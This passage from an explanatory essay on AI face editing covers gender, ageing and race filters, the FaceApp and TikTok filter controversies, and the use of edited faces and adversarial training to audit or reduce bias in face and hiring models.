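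The conflict between these interviews and the magazine's accounts is smaller than it looks from the numbers. Goetz recruited through Facebook pages for transgender communities, so the participants had already settled on words for their gender. Only three regularly used selfie filters, and all the participants had to try both filters, including one that many would never have chosen. The study is good evidence that Snapchat's two filters suited few transgender people, but it doesn't test whether a filter helps somebody who is still unsure of their gender.

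Better tools might drop the male and female categories. For *Cataloging Augmented, Ambivalent Transgender Futures* (2025), Khan, Brewster and colleagues held seven workshops in which 44 transgender participants made small booklets about the augmented-reality tools they wanted. One participant preferred filters that play with light and colour, or turn the user into a lemon, over filters that imitate a particular human look. Many participants of colour criticised technology that whitens skin or applies European ideas of male and female features. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes other workshops, led by Kat Brewster, on an app that would let people alter parts of their faces without naming a gender and control who sees the pictures. Existing methods could supply some of this. For example, UP-FacE's 23 separate facial measurements would let a user change the jaw without also adding lipstick.

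### Meeting one's older face

Many people save too little for old age, and some psychologists think this is partly because their older self feels like a stranger. People make more sacrifices for those they feel close to. *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* explains that, by the same reasoning, people who identify more strongly with their future self should do more to benefit it. Showing people an aged photograph of themselves is a quick way to try to strengthen this identification, since it requires no reflection or writing.

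Hal Hershfield and colleagues tested the idea in a series of experiments summarised in *Looking Back From the Future*. In one, people who saw an aged picture of themselves rated their future self as 1.1 points more similar to them on a seven-point scale than a control group did. They also put more of their salary into a hypothetical retirement fund. The researchers attributed the extra saving to the greater similarity, but they had randomly assigned only the pictures, which could have affected saving in other ways.

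According to the Russell Sage Foundation, Daniel Goldstein, who worked on the project, suggested that employers age the photo on a worker's identity card and show it on the company's benefits page, where the worker could change their pension contributions in a few clicks.

A bank in Mexico later tried something similar with real money. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) describes text messages that asked customers to contribute to their retirement savings and invited them to look at a picture of themselves at 60. The researchers put the benefit at 500 times the cost. Text messages are so cheap that even a small rise in saving could produce that ratio. The ratio is a good reason for a bank to send the pictures, but it doesn't show that they changed most customers' behaviour.

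People can also react badly to their aged faces. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, randomly assigned 203 workers in Hong Kong, aged 41 on average, to see either an aged photograph of themselves or a current one. The workers then kept a diary for five days and answered questions about retirement planning six months later. Those who saw their aged faces felt more negative about their future selves, which made them feel less close to those selves. Hershfield's participants had shown the opposite effect. An editor that exaggerates wrinkles, which *StarGAN*'s classification loss can encourage, might therefore defeat the purpose of the picture.

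Researchers have also used aged faces to try to reduce other short-sighted behaviour, such as delinquency. In an experiment by Van Gelder and colleagues, also summarised in *Looking Back From the Future*, high-school students received a daily message from a social-media account whose profile picture was their own aged face. The students' future selves became slightly more vivid, by 0.26 points, and this was linked to a fall in delinquency. The students reported their own delinquency, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

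Health campaigns could use these edits to show the effects of habits as well as age. *Editing Self-Image* proposes showing people how they might look in ten years if they exercise or if they smoke, provided that developers have "the right data". An editing tool trained on photographs labelled only by age cannot separate the effects of cigarettes or sunlight from those of time. Even with labels for smoking, it might learn other differences between smokers and non-smokers, such as time spent outdoors. A frightening picture might still persuade someone to quit, but presenting it as a forecast would be misleading.

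### Actors and missing children

Film studios have the simplest case for re-ageing. The picture only has to be convincing, because the audience knows it is watching fiction and the director can reject a bad result. A younger Arnold Schwarzenegger appeared in *Terminator Genisys* in 2015, and *Editing Self-Image* describes digitally de-ageing famous actors as commonplace. Disney built FRAN for this kind of work.

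If a child disappeared at 4 and would now be 14, the last photograph is a poor guide for the public, and a new picture has to resemble a real person whom nobody searching may have seen for years. The review describes a method by Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues that adds the typical differences between age groups to a photograph, much as the St Andrews method did. It can age a photograph of a baby through every stage up to old age.

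Typical differences can lengthen a child's face and sharpen the jaw, but they can't show which of the parents' features the child grew into. The review warns that later appearance depends on genetic traits that a photograph doesn't show and on circumstances nobody can foresee. Kar and colleagues' small test on celebrities found only moderate resemblance between aged faces and real later photographs, and those celebrities were easier subjects than a growing child. A search team might do better to publish several plausible faces, which DiverAge can generate, because the public may rule out the right child if a single picture is wrong.

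### Edited faces as a test for discrimination

Face editing can also help detect unfair treatment. Suppose an employer's screening software gives higher scores to photographs of men than of women. The men may be older, better lit or more often in suits, and the software may be responding to any of these differences. A *counterfactual face* is an edited copy of a photograph meant to differ from the original in only one attribute. If the software scores a woman's photograph at 0.62 and a copy in which she looks like a man at 0.70, and nothing else has changed, then her apparent gender caused the difference of 0.08.

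An auditor repeats this for many people and takes the average:

*average effect = (1/N) × Σ [f(x′ᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]*

*xᵢ* is the original photograph of person *i*, *x′ᵢ* is the edited copy, *f* is the score from the software, and *N* is the number of people. An average of zero does not show that the software ignores gender. If half the applicants gain 0.2 from the edit and half lose 0.2, the average is zero even though gender strongly affects the scores. Auditors therefore also need to count how many decisions change from yes to no, or from no to yes.

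Denton and colleagues applied this logic in 2019 to a classifier that detects smiles. They trained it on CelebA, used a face generator to alter other attributes one at a time, and measured how the classifier's output changed. Several of the alterations affected its smile predictions.

The main weakness of such an audit is that the edit may also change a second attribute. An edit used to test a smile classifier must leave the expression unchanged, but one of Goetz's participants noticed that with Snapchat's masculine filter it took much more facial movement to produce anything like a smile. If an auditor used that filter and the classifier detected fewer smiles among the masculine faces, the classifier might be correct. The feminine filter would cause a similar problem in a test of hiring software, because it also smooths the skin and adds makeup, and the software might favour clear skin regardless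 of gender.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to deal with this problem in a 2020 study of software that classifies gender. They generated sets of matched faces in which attributes such as skin tone and gender varied in steps. To check whether each edit had worked as intended, they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, label the images, as described in *CAT* (Li and Abd-Almageed, 2022). If a change in skin tone had also shortened the hair, the labels could reveal it.

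A conventional comparison of real photographs had suggested that the software's errors depended on gender and skin colour. The experiment with generated faces instead found effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Both results can be right for the pictures they used. If darker-skinned women in a collection of real photographs more often have short hair, errors due to hair length will look like errors due to skin colour. The experiment is better evidence of what causes the errors, but the comparison of real photographs remains a better measure of who is harmed, because those women suffer the errors whatever the cause.

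Researchers can run the same kind of test on human decision-makers. In *Smiles in Profiles*, Athey and colleagues studied a website where people lend small sums to borrowers after seeing their profiles. They first used computer vision to relate features of the profile photographs to lenders' past choices. This could not show that smiling itself affected those choices, because borrowers who smile may differ from other borrowers in many ways. They then ran an online experiment with generated profile pictures that differed in a specific feature and estimated its effect on people's willingness to lend.

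A borrower can upload a smiling photograph, and a lending website can encourage everyone to do so, but it cannot reasonably ask a borrower to change gender. Athey and colleagues used their estimates to look for policies on changeable features, such as smiling, that would make lending fairer without reducing how much people lend.

Labels show only the changes that someone thought to ask about. Another safeguard is to have the generator redraw each original face without editing it, then compare the edited copy with the redrawn one. Both pictures then have the same loss of likeness and artificial sheen, so these can't explain a difference in scores. This comparison can't reveal other changes that come with the requested edit.

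More realistic editors still need these checks. Seo and colleagues found that recent ones often lighten skin when the user hasn't requested it. If an auditor used them to show people as doctors and then tested whether software favours doctors, the test would partly measure whether the software favours lighter skin.

### Race-transformed photographs as training data

Edited faces may also help to correct a bias in face-recognition systems, which have often made more mistakes with some racial groups than with others. In *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation*, Yucer, Akçay and colleagues (2020) wanted to make race less useful for telling people apart. If the training photographs show the same person as African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, the four categories in their data, a network has to rely on other features to recognise that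 person.

They trained six CycleGAN models, one for each pair of groups, and matched the training pictures by gender so that the models would not learn to change gender along with race.

Yucer and colleagues first used a balanced collection with 300 people from each group. They made three transformed copies of each photograph and trained three kinds of recognition network with and without the copies. The networks had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, on 6,000 pairs from each group. Average accuracy was higher with the copies for all three networks, by 0.38 to 1.51 percentage points. But the copies also made the training set four times as large, so some of the improvement may have come from having more pictures.

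The second test is closer to practice because it used a much larger collection in which most people were Caucasian. They transformed only the photographs of the other groups. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the one network they tested.

| Group | Original photographs | With transformed copies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 89.45 | 90.10 | +0.65 |
| Asian | 87.61 | 87.73 | +0.12 |
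| Caucasian | 94.71 | 93.72 | −0.99 |
| Indian | 91.21 | 90.50 | −0.71 |
| Average | 90.75 | 90.51 | −0.24 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, Caucasian and Asian, shrank from 7.10 points to 5.99, almost entirely because the network got worse at recognising Caucasian faces. Accuracy on Asian faces rose by 0.12 points, or about 7 of the 6,000 pairs. Accuracy on African faces rose by about 39 pairs, a real but small benefit, and accuracy on Indian faces fell by about 43 pairs, even though photographs of Indian faces were among those transformed.

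The quality of the edits limited their usefulness. When Yucer and colleagues gave the transformed pictures to a race classifier, it assigned only 49% to the intended group. Training CycleGAN for longer raised that figure but made face recognition worse. CycleGAN changed skin, eyes and hair first, then the features that made each person recognisable, so the recognition network was learning to treat pictures of different-looking people as the same person.

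Li and Abd-Almageed avoided this problem by choosing a task that doesn't require recognising anybody. They generated new faces to train classifiers for sex and for attributes such as hair colour. If most blond people in the original collection are women, for example, a developer can add generated blond men until blondness no longer predicts a person's sex.

To make a blond face, their method starts with a few generated faces that people have labelled as blond or not blond. It compares the lists of numbers the generator used to make them, looking for positions where all the blond faces have similar values and positions where blond faces differ strongly from the others. Copying the blond values at these positions into a new random list should produce a new blond face, which nobody has to label by hand. Classifiers trained with the added faces were about as accurate as before and did better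 on a range of fairness measures.

The positions for blond hair may also affect other attributes. Li and Abd-Almageed reduced this overlap by using different layers of the generator for different attributes, with broad features in the coarse layers and small details in the fine ones.

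## The case against converting faces between groups

Yucer and colleagues changed the apparent race of faces to train a network. FaceApp offered the public the same kind of edit in August 2017 and withdrew it within a day. In April it had dropped an earlier filter, which made people look whiter. Critics raised several objections to the two filters, and answering one often does not answer the others.

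### FaceApp's "hot" and ethnicity filters

FaceApp came to iPhones in January 2017 and to Android phones in February. One of its filters, called "hot", was meant to make people look more attractive. In April, users with darker skin noticed that it made them paler. The BBC's *FaceApp sorry for 'racist' filter that lightens skin to make users 'hot'* (2017) quotes a reviewer who tried it on a picture of a friend and found that it lightened her skin, removed her glasses and left her "unrecognisable".

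Yaroslav Goncharov, FaceApp's founder and chief executive, apologised for an "unquestionably serious issue" and blamed "training set bias". He first replaced the filter's complimentary name with "spark" but left its effect unchanged. FaceApp dropped the filter on 25 April, according to Colorlines' *FaceApp Removes 'Spark' Filter Following Whitewashing Accusations* (2017).

Training-set bias can mean that a collection has too few dark-skinned faces or that its labels favour light-skinned ones. Montgomery, in *This App Removed A Filter After People Complained It Was Racist*, suggested that FaceApp had trained on too few dark faces. But in an editor that adds the difference between two groups, a shortage of dark faces is not enough to cause lightening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection has 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned faces, and that labellers call 30% of each "hot".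 Light-skinned faces then make up 90% of both the "hot" group and the rest, so the difference between the groups includes no change in skin tone. If the labellers instead call 30% of the light faces "hot" but only 10% of the dark ones, the shares are 96% and 88%, and the editor learns to lighten skin.

Montgomery also found that the filter lightened faces that were already white. This is better explained by a network that had learned to link pale skin with attractiveness than by one that handled dark skin badly. Outsiders cannot determine which explanation is correct because FaceApp has not fully disclosed how its edits work. But Digital Trends (2017) reported that the company had developed the "hotness" model itself, which would make it responsible for the choice of photographs and labels.

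On 9 August, FaceApp notified its users of four new filters called "Asian", "Black", "Caucasian" and "Indian". Goncharov told reporters that the filters were "designed to be equal in all aspects" and had no positive or negative connotations. All four had the same icon, and the app shuffled their order for every photograph. FaceApp told BuzzFeed News that "spark" had been "quite a different case" because that filter implied an improvement, which made it unacceptable for it to implicitly change a person's ethnicity (*FaceApp Introduced Blackface And Yellowface Selfie Filters*).

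FaceApp defended the filters for only a few hours. Mic's *Photo-editing app FaceApp updates with Asian, Black, Caucasian and Indian filters* (2017) first reported them, and about five hours later Goncharov emailed to say that FaceApp would remove them. The company gave BuzzFeed News no reason for the removal.

Goncharov had a fair answer to the complaint about April's filter. Somebody who taps "Black" has asked for a change of apparent race, and the menu doesn't present any group as the best, because its icons are identical and appear in a random order. But when The Washington Post asked him about people who objected to the filters existing at all, he replied only that FaceApp would remove the filters (*How did FaceApp think people would react to their new change-your-race filters?*, 2017).

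### Stereotypes, costumes and categories

Many critics thought the filters depicted stereotypes. Cosmopolitan's *FaceApp Ethnicity Filters Make You Look Like a Different Race* (2017) said they changed skin, facial features and hair texture "to fit ethnic stereotypes". A 16-year-old New Yorker who identifies as half Black and half White sent BuzzFeed News her results and pointed out the enlarged lips in the "Black" one.

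Wirth (2022), in *Inter|Face Experiments*, explains that FaceApp extrapolates from its training photographs what an "old", "male" or "smiling" face most probably looks like. A "Black" filter built this way reduces the wide variety of Black people's faces to the features common in one collection of photographs.

Training with a classifier can make the problem worse, because it rewards features that distinguish a group, even if most of the group's members lack them. Suppose that 40% of people in one group and 5% in another have a certain nose shape. If a dataset has equal numbers from both groups, eight out of nine faces with that nose shape belong to the first group, so it is strong evidence of membership. A generator trained to produce faces that the classifier assigns to the first group may therefore add it to nearly every face.

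Treating four filters equally doesn't answer this objection, since all four could be equally stereotyped. Editing tools might help by offering several different results, as DiverAge does for ageing, or by changing fewer features.

Critics of ethnicity filters complain that they let people wear another group's appearance as a costume. Making the filters more realistic doesn't answer this complaint and may strengthen it. The Daily Dot compared the filters to blackface in vaudeville, in which performers darkened their skin to make fun of Black people. *FaceApp removes ‘Yellowface’ and ‘Blackface’ ethnicity filters after racism storm* (Resonate, 2017) quotes The Verge calling them "a sort of digital blackface". On this view, a user can give offence without meaning to, because the picture repeats a practice used to ridicule people.

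Snapchat had faced the same complaint in 2016. Its Bob Marley filter darkened users' skin and gave them dreadlocks. Critics said another filter, which the company described as inspired by anime, turned users into caricatures of Asians. Snapchat replied that Marley's estate had cooperated on the Marley filter, but the estate could only give permission to use his likeness, not permission on behalf of everyone with dark skin.

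The costume objection is strongest for pictures that people share for amusement. It is weaker when someone looks at an edited selfie in private out of curiosity about a mixed family background, and it barely applies to Yucer and colleagues' training pictures, which nobody used as a costume. The stereotype objection still applies in both of these last two cases.

FaceApp's choice of categories was also a problem. Several people noticed that the app listed "Indian" separately from "Asian", although India is in Asia. The Daily Dot's reporter, who is Filipino and white, tried the "Asian" filter and got a face that was "clearly not the Philippines". More categories would help in such cases. FairFace, a research collection of face photographs, has seven racial groups, for example, and separates East Asian from Southeast Asian faces. But someone still has to decide where each group ends, and people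 of mixed descent have to choose a single group.

Gender edits, which offer only two categories, have the same problem. A user who chooses "female" gets the annotators' idea of a woman, and many of Goetz's participants wanted neither of Snapchat's two results. Separate controls for each feature, such as UP-FacE's, would avoid much of this problem.

### Beauty filters and white features

Critics of the "hot" filter had a different complaint, that it ranked groups by treating one group's features as more beautiful. MIT Technology Review's *How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism* (2021) describes a woman it calls Lise, who already blamed her dark skin for the abuse she suffered. Her mother, aunts and friends used skin-lightening creams, and social media reinforced the message that dark skin was undesirable.

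Riccio and Oliver (2022), in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, tested whether beauty filters make faces look more White. They used a copy of the FairFace collection to which researchers had applied eight popular Instagram filters. They ran two programs that classify race on the original and filtered versions of 5,000 faces from each of the seven racial groups. The table shows each program's average score, out of 100, for the label "White".

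| Group | DeepFace, original | DeepFace, filtered | FairFace, original | FairFace, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| East Asian | 10.8 | 14.0 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Indian | 10.1 | 15.1 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Latino | 20.7 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 27.7 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.9 | 12.5 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| White | 53.5 | 57.9 | 76.4 | 81.4 |

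The score rose for every group with both programs, including for faces already labelled White. This consistency is the best evidence in the study, because most of the changes are small. Filtered Black faces still scored only 6 or 7 out of 100, so the filters did not make Black people look White to the software.

The classifiers are unreliable measures. FairFace gave unfiltered Indian faces an average "White" score of 42, and Riccio and Oliver acknowledge that it leans towards that label. They could not tell how much of the shift came from the filters and how much from the classifiers. Beauty filters also smooth the skin, which might confuse a classifier as blurring does, though later tests found that blurring alone usually produced a much smaller shift towards "White". The photographs were about 300 pixels across, and Riccio and Oliver expect the filters to have more effect on sharper ones.

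It is harder to say which features are "white". *Filters of Identity* (2025) reports that Bold Glamour, a TikTok filter, moves faces towards Western standards of beauty, with lighter skin, fuller lips, smaller noses and larger eyes. Yet the teenager who complained to BuzzFeed News saw fuller lips as part of a Black stereotype. Riccio and Oliver mention a possible explanation from earlier criticism of beauty filters, that people may admire some features on white faces but reject them on others.

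Reports also disagree about what Bold Glamour does to skin. The Independent's *Viral ‘chubby filter’ videos removed from TikTok after outcry over body shaming* (2025) describes it as bronzing the skin. Both descriptions could be right if the filter darkens pale skin and lightens dark skin towards the same intermediate tone, which would make faces more alike without making everyone paler.

Newer image generators show a stronger ranking of groups by attractiveness, though the evidence comes from invented faces, not edited selfies. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators for images of people of various backgrounds in eight jobs, without mentioning looks. They scored the faces with software trained on people's ratings of attractiveness. White faces scored highest on average and Nigerian faces lowest.

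The scoring software might favour White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also scored real photographs. On their main measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. A constant preference in the software cannot explain the larger gap. Faces requested as "Nigerian" also scored lower than those requested as "Black", and "Mexican" faces scored lower than "Hispanic/Latino" ones. A more specific category may therefore describe a person more accurately and still produce a less flattering picture.

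Alvero and colleagues then tested whether such faces affect how people judge others. In a simulated hiring task, 570 participants rated job candidates, including a set of real people whom every participant saw. Participants who also saw AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness recommended 72.5% of these real candidates for an interview, compared with 77.4% for participants who saw only unedited photographs and 78.2% for those who saw retouched ones. Ordinary retouching therefore did no measurable harm here, but it was mild, smoothing and brightening the skin without changing the shape of the face.

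Beauty filters can also reduce some kinds of bias, because good-looking people lose some of their advantage when everyone looks attractive. *Lookism* (2024) applied a beauty filter to photographs of 462 people and found that it could weaken the effect of attractiveness on how others saw them. But the filter also widened the gap in perceived intelligence between men and women, in men's favour. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) ran a similar test on AI models that judge pictures. Beautified faces increased gender bias in all but two of the models, but reduced race and age bias in some.

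General-purpose editors can apply a standard of beauty even when nobody has asked for it. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) found that the software had also "improved" her face, and she began to see herself differently. Seo and colleagues found that recent editors often lighten skin, which suggests that her case was not just bad luck. FaceApp could remove a button marked "hot", but an editor that makes the same kind of change while adding a dog has no such button to remove.

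Regulators have started to restrict beauty filters for children. In a summer 2026 settlement, Meta, the owner of Instagram, agreed to block minors from using filters that imitate cosmetic procedures or heavy makeup. NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much' filter?* (2026) reports that US state officials must now tell the company which filters to block. Such a rule may be hard to apply to skin lightening, because a change in colour can look like better lighting.

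### Why ageing and gender edits survived

FaceApp's ageing and gender edits were still available when Wirth tried the app in August 2022. The distinction between these edits and race filters dates from the original dispute. The Next Web's *FaceApp’s ‘black,’ ‘white,’ and ‘Asian’ filters* (2017) accepted edits that added smiles or wrinkles or changed gender, but called race "more thorny" because of the history of people using makeup to imitate other groups.

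The objection that these edits treat group membership as a costume mostly doesn't apply to ageing, perhaps because everyone ages. A woman of 35 who makes herself look 70 is looking at a possible version of her own future. The stereotype objection still applies, because an ageing edit may give every old face the same deep wrinkles. Yeung and Chung's participants reacted badly to their own aged faces, but that doesn't show whether ageing filters make people think less of those who are already old.

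Shared experience cannot explain why the gender edits survived, since most users will never live as another gender. Some people defended these edits, including transgender people who say the pictures helped them understand themselves. Bailey Coffman, however, objected to people posting gender-swapped pictures as a joke, in almost the same words as the costume objection. BuzzFeed News noted that some people liked the ethnicity filters too, but Goncharov's statement defended the filters as equal to each other without describing anything useful that people could do with them.

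The history of racial caricature explains why the reaction in August was so quick. Reporters and users already knew the word "blackface" and what was wrong with the practice. But comedians have also long dressed as women for laughs, so a history of mockery does not by itself explain why people treated race edits differently from gender edits. It probably mattered that people were willing to publicly defend another use of the gender edits.

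FaceApp also had commercial reasons to treat the edits differently. Ageing and gender edits had made the app famous, while the ethnicity filters were only hours old and the company had little to lose by removing them. When FaceApp became popular again in July 2019, the main dispute was about what the company did with people's photographs. FaceApp never explained its decision, so all these reasons remain guesses. The fact that it kept the gender edits also shows little about whether the objections to them are sound. The category objection applies to a choice between two genders at least as strongly as to a choice among four ethnic groups.

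Adding smiles has caused much less protest, but it can also impose one culture's habits. Ideas about when to smile for a portrait, and how broadly, have varied by place and period. An editor trained on recent celebrity photographs will tend to add the kind of smile celebrities give photographers. FaceApp users put smiles on solemn sitters in portraits at a Dutch museum, which was funny because the expression didn't belong there. The same edit to a passport-style photograph of someone who considers a broad smile insincere could misrepresent that person. The concern is smaller when people choose the smile for themselves, especially with an editor as adjustable as GANimation.

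### The weight and Down's syndrome filters of 2025

In March 2025, a filter that made people look heavier spread on TikTok. A user had created it in CapCut, a video editor owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Videos typically showed a thin person, then gradually applied the "chubby filter", often with captions or comments expressing disgust. The New Daily (2025) reported that one creator responded to critics by calling it "a joke" and "a harmless filter".

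People with larger bodies saw themselves in the part of the video that was supposed to be funny. A woman named Emma told the BBC, in an interview quoted by Thred, that she was "essentially the 'after' photo". Her complaint is the costume objection applied to weight, since thin users had a body like hers only until the video ended.

The episode also exposes a weakness in Goncharov's defence. A developer can control what a menu implies about a group, but has much less control over what people do with the results. Goncharov had tried to keep FaceApp's ethnicity filters neutral through their icons and order, but users of the "chubby" filter supplied the ranking themselves, without needing an insulting icon or name to prompt them.

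Some of the harm may have been serious. In RNZ's *TikTok pulls problematic 'chubby filter'*, Emma Thomas, who treats eating disorders in New Zealand, said almost all her younger clients had mentioned seeing the filter online. Some told her it had made their week distressing or set back their recovery. Their accounts show that the filter reached people for whom a joke about weight could be dangerous, but not how it affected most viewers, because her clients were unusually vulnerable and there was no comparison group.

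CapCut withdrew the filter after the criticism. TikTok stopped recommending videos that used it and blocked them from teenagers' accounts while it reviewed them. The new filter had no history comparable to blackface, so a protest can succeed without a tradition of racial caricature behind it, and in this case the users' open contempt seems to have been enough.

People have used face editing to pose as having Down's syndrome in stolen videos. 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* describes a network of Instagram accounts that took videos from real creators and altered the creators' faces to look as though they had the condition. Some of the accounts sent viewers to sites where the operators sold sexual content. *The disturbing TikTok trend sexualising fake Down syndrome faces using AI filters* (Fabiani, 2025) reports that similar videos had gone viral on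 TikTok by May 2025.

The people in the original videos had not agreed to this use, but their permission would have removed only part of the wrong, because the operators would still have been making money by turning the appearance of disabled people into a sexual novelty. More accurate faces would not have fixed this and might have deceived more viewers.

Editors can also erase a disability or other visible difference. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (October 2026) reported that an AI edit of a workplace photograph had removed the signs of Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition. BBC Wales tested several AI tools and found that some removed visible differences from other pictures too. This resembles the complaint about FaceApp's "hot" filter more than the one about its ethnicity filters, because the software treated a facial feature as a flaw to correct.

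## The case for training models to ignore group membership

An employer's screening software could also treat a feature of an applicant's face as a flaw, and the applicant would probably never find out. Supporters of attribute-blind training argue that software that uses photographs to help decide who gets an interview should not be able to use gender, age or race. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) uses a strict definition, under which a decision is fair if it does not depend on such a variable.

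Employers may soon have more reason to use photographs in decisions. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* used AI to estimate personality traits from photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. The estimates predicted pay and career moves about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. A network that estimates personality from a face could easily use gender or race as a clue. Marius Guenzel, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that society should be careful with such technology, especially when it "relies on traits that individuals can't easily change".

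The argument holds even if some differences in hiring rates are justified. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) builds on a distinction in US employment law. A difference between groups may be lawful if it comes from job-related qualifications, such as education and experience, but not if it comes from stand-ins for group membership, such as a name or address. A photograph shows almost nothing about qualifications, so the case for removing gender is stronger for a photograph than for a whole application.

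### Why deleting the label is not enough

Edwards and Storkey point out that a company's software can still use information about gender after the company deletes the gender column from its records, because that information can "leak" back through anything associated with gender.

Suppose a company used to invite 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women to interview. In their application photographs, 50% of the men and 2% of the women wear a tie. If equal numbers of men and women applied, the company invited 59% of applicants with a tie and 47% of those without one, even though it ignored ties when choosing. Software trained on these decisions and photographs will learn to favour ties, and therefore men, even if it has no record of anyone's gender.

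Removing a cue such as a tie from a photo would do little to hide a person's gender, because the face itself reveals it, even after a network has reduced the face to a list of numbers. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) found that encrypting the lists produced by ArcFace, a face-recognition model, cut a classifier's score for gender from 0.99 to about 0.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this kind of encryption lets a program calculate with data it cannot decrypt, so a hiring model could still base its decisions on gender even if no outsider could read it.

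Covering part of the face doesn't solve the problem either. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) describes a system that masks part of a face to protect people who use AI photo editors. Classifiers could still predict gender about as well after masking as before, probably from hairstyle, jawline or clothing.

### Removing an attribute with an adversary

Edwards and Storkey's solution was to train a network to discard the attribute. Their system has four parts, each a neural network. For a hiring decision, they would work like this:

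1. The *encoder* turns the application into a representation.
2. The *predictor* uses the representation to estimate whether the applicant should get an interview.
3. The *adversary* uses the same representation to guess the applicant's gender.
4. The *decoder* tries to rebuild the original application from the representation.

A single loss combines their results:

L = αC + βD + γE

*C* is the difference between the original and the rebuilt application, *E* is the predictor's error, and *D* measures how well the adversary performs. The developer chooses the weights α, β and γ. Training adjusts the adversary to maximise *L* and the other three networks to minimise it.

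*D* is the average logarithm of the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct gender. It is −0.11 if that probability is always 90% and −0.69 if it is always 50%. With β set to 1, an encoder that lowers the probability from 90% to 50% therefore reduces the total loss by 0.58.

Without the other two terms, the encoder could defeat the adversary by producing the same list of numbers for everybody, which would also be useless to the employer. The predictor's error prevents this by penalising the loss of information relevant to the interview, and the rebuilding error penalises the loss of any other information. A developer who will use the representation for only one decision can set α to zero and do without the decoder.

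Training alternates between the adversary and the other networks. It can go wrong if the adversary is too good, because the encoder then gets only a weak signal about how to improve, or too poor, because the signal is then useless. Edwards and Storkey found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above a level such as 90%, and the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy fell below a level such as 60%.

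Edwards and Storkey traced the general idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, but took their inspiration from a method for a different problem. A network trained on computer-generated images often does badly on real photographs. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) dealt with this by training an adversary to tell which collection an image came from, and training the main network to make the two collections indistinguishable. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues developed the method further in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). Edwards and Storkey replaced the two collections of images with two groups of people.

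Ganin and colleagues' version shows most clearly what the trade-off weight does. Training a network means calculating, for each of its settings, how fast a loss would rise or fall if that setting increased slightly. They combine two such slopes:

*combined slope = slope of the prediction loss − λ × slope of the adversary's loss*

Training lowers a setting when the combined slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. Suppose raising one setting makes a hiring network respond more strongly to lipstick. Lipstick helps predict the company's past decisions, so the prediction loss has a slope of −0.3. It helps even more to predict gender, so the adversary's loss has a slope of −0.5. If λ is 0.2, the combined slope is −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, and the network learns to use lipstick more. If λ is 1, the combined slope is −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, and it learns to use lipstick less. By choosing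 λ, the developer decides how much useful information to give up to hide gender.

In Edwards and Storkey's method, the size of β relative to γ has the same role. They tested the method on census records of 45,222 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year while hiding gender. As β grew relative to γ, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners shrank, until further increases made little difference. On these records and on hospital records, where the hidden attribute was race, their method balanced accuracy and equality better than an earlier one for most of the trade-offs they tried.

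Their one experiment with portraits removed text that they had printed over the pictures. They did not try to remove gender from a face, which they described as a harder problem for later because gender affects the whole picture.

### What it means for the adversary to do no better than chance

If the adversary can only guess, the representation should contain nothing about gender that a decision could use. Ganin and colleagues measure how far apart two groups are with a formula that takes only the adversary's error rate, ε:

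d = 2(1 − 2ε)

An adversary that is never wrong gives a distance of 2. With equal numbers in each group, one that is wrong half the time gives a distance of 0.

Edwards and Storkey prove that the gap between the groups' acceptance rates can be at most half this distance. If the adversary is wrong about 45% of people, the gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points, and if it is wrong about 50%, the gap must be zero. The proof assumes that the adversary is the best in a family of classifiers that includes the employer's own. In practice, a stronger adversary may recover group information that a weaker one missed, as *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns.

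The guarantee is useful in practice because one organisation can remove gender from the representation and then pass it to others, who can train whatever classifiers they like on it. An auditor would have to check the representation only once, rather than every decision others make with it.

But equal acceptance rates may be the wrong goal if more people in one group are qualified. *Equality of opportunity* instead requires that people who merit a positive decision receive it at the same rate in every group. Quadrianto and colleagues describe how to adapt the adversarial method to this criterion by training the adversary only on people whose correct outcome is positive. The encoder then has to hide gender only among qualified applicants.

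Chance accuracy is also not always 50%. In *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification*, Teru and Chakraborty (2019) trained an encoder to hide race. Their adversary's accuracy peaked at 94.3% and had fallen to 61% when they ran out of computing time. Their target was 20%, because there were five racial categories. But they reported that about 88% of their training pictures belonged to one category. On such pictures, a program that always named that category would be right 88% of the time, so it is hard to know how much information about race the encoder still kept at 61%.

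### The same method as an editor

Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues at Facebook used almost the same training to build a face editor in *Fader Networks* (2017). They also trained an encoder against an adversary that tried to recover an attribute from the representation. They then gave the attribute back to the decoder as a separate number, which the user can turn up or down.

For a photograph *x* with the attribute label *y*, their encoder and decoder minimise

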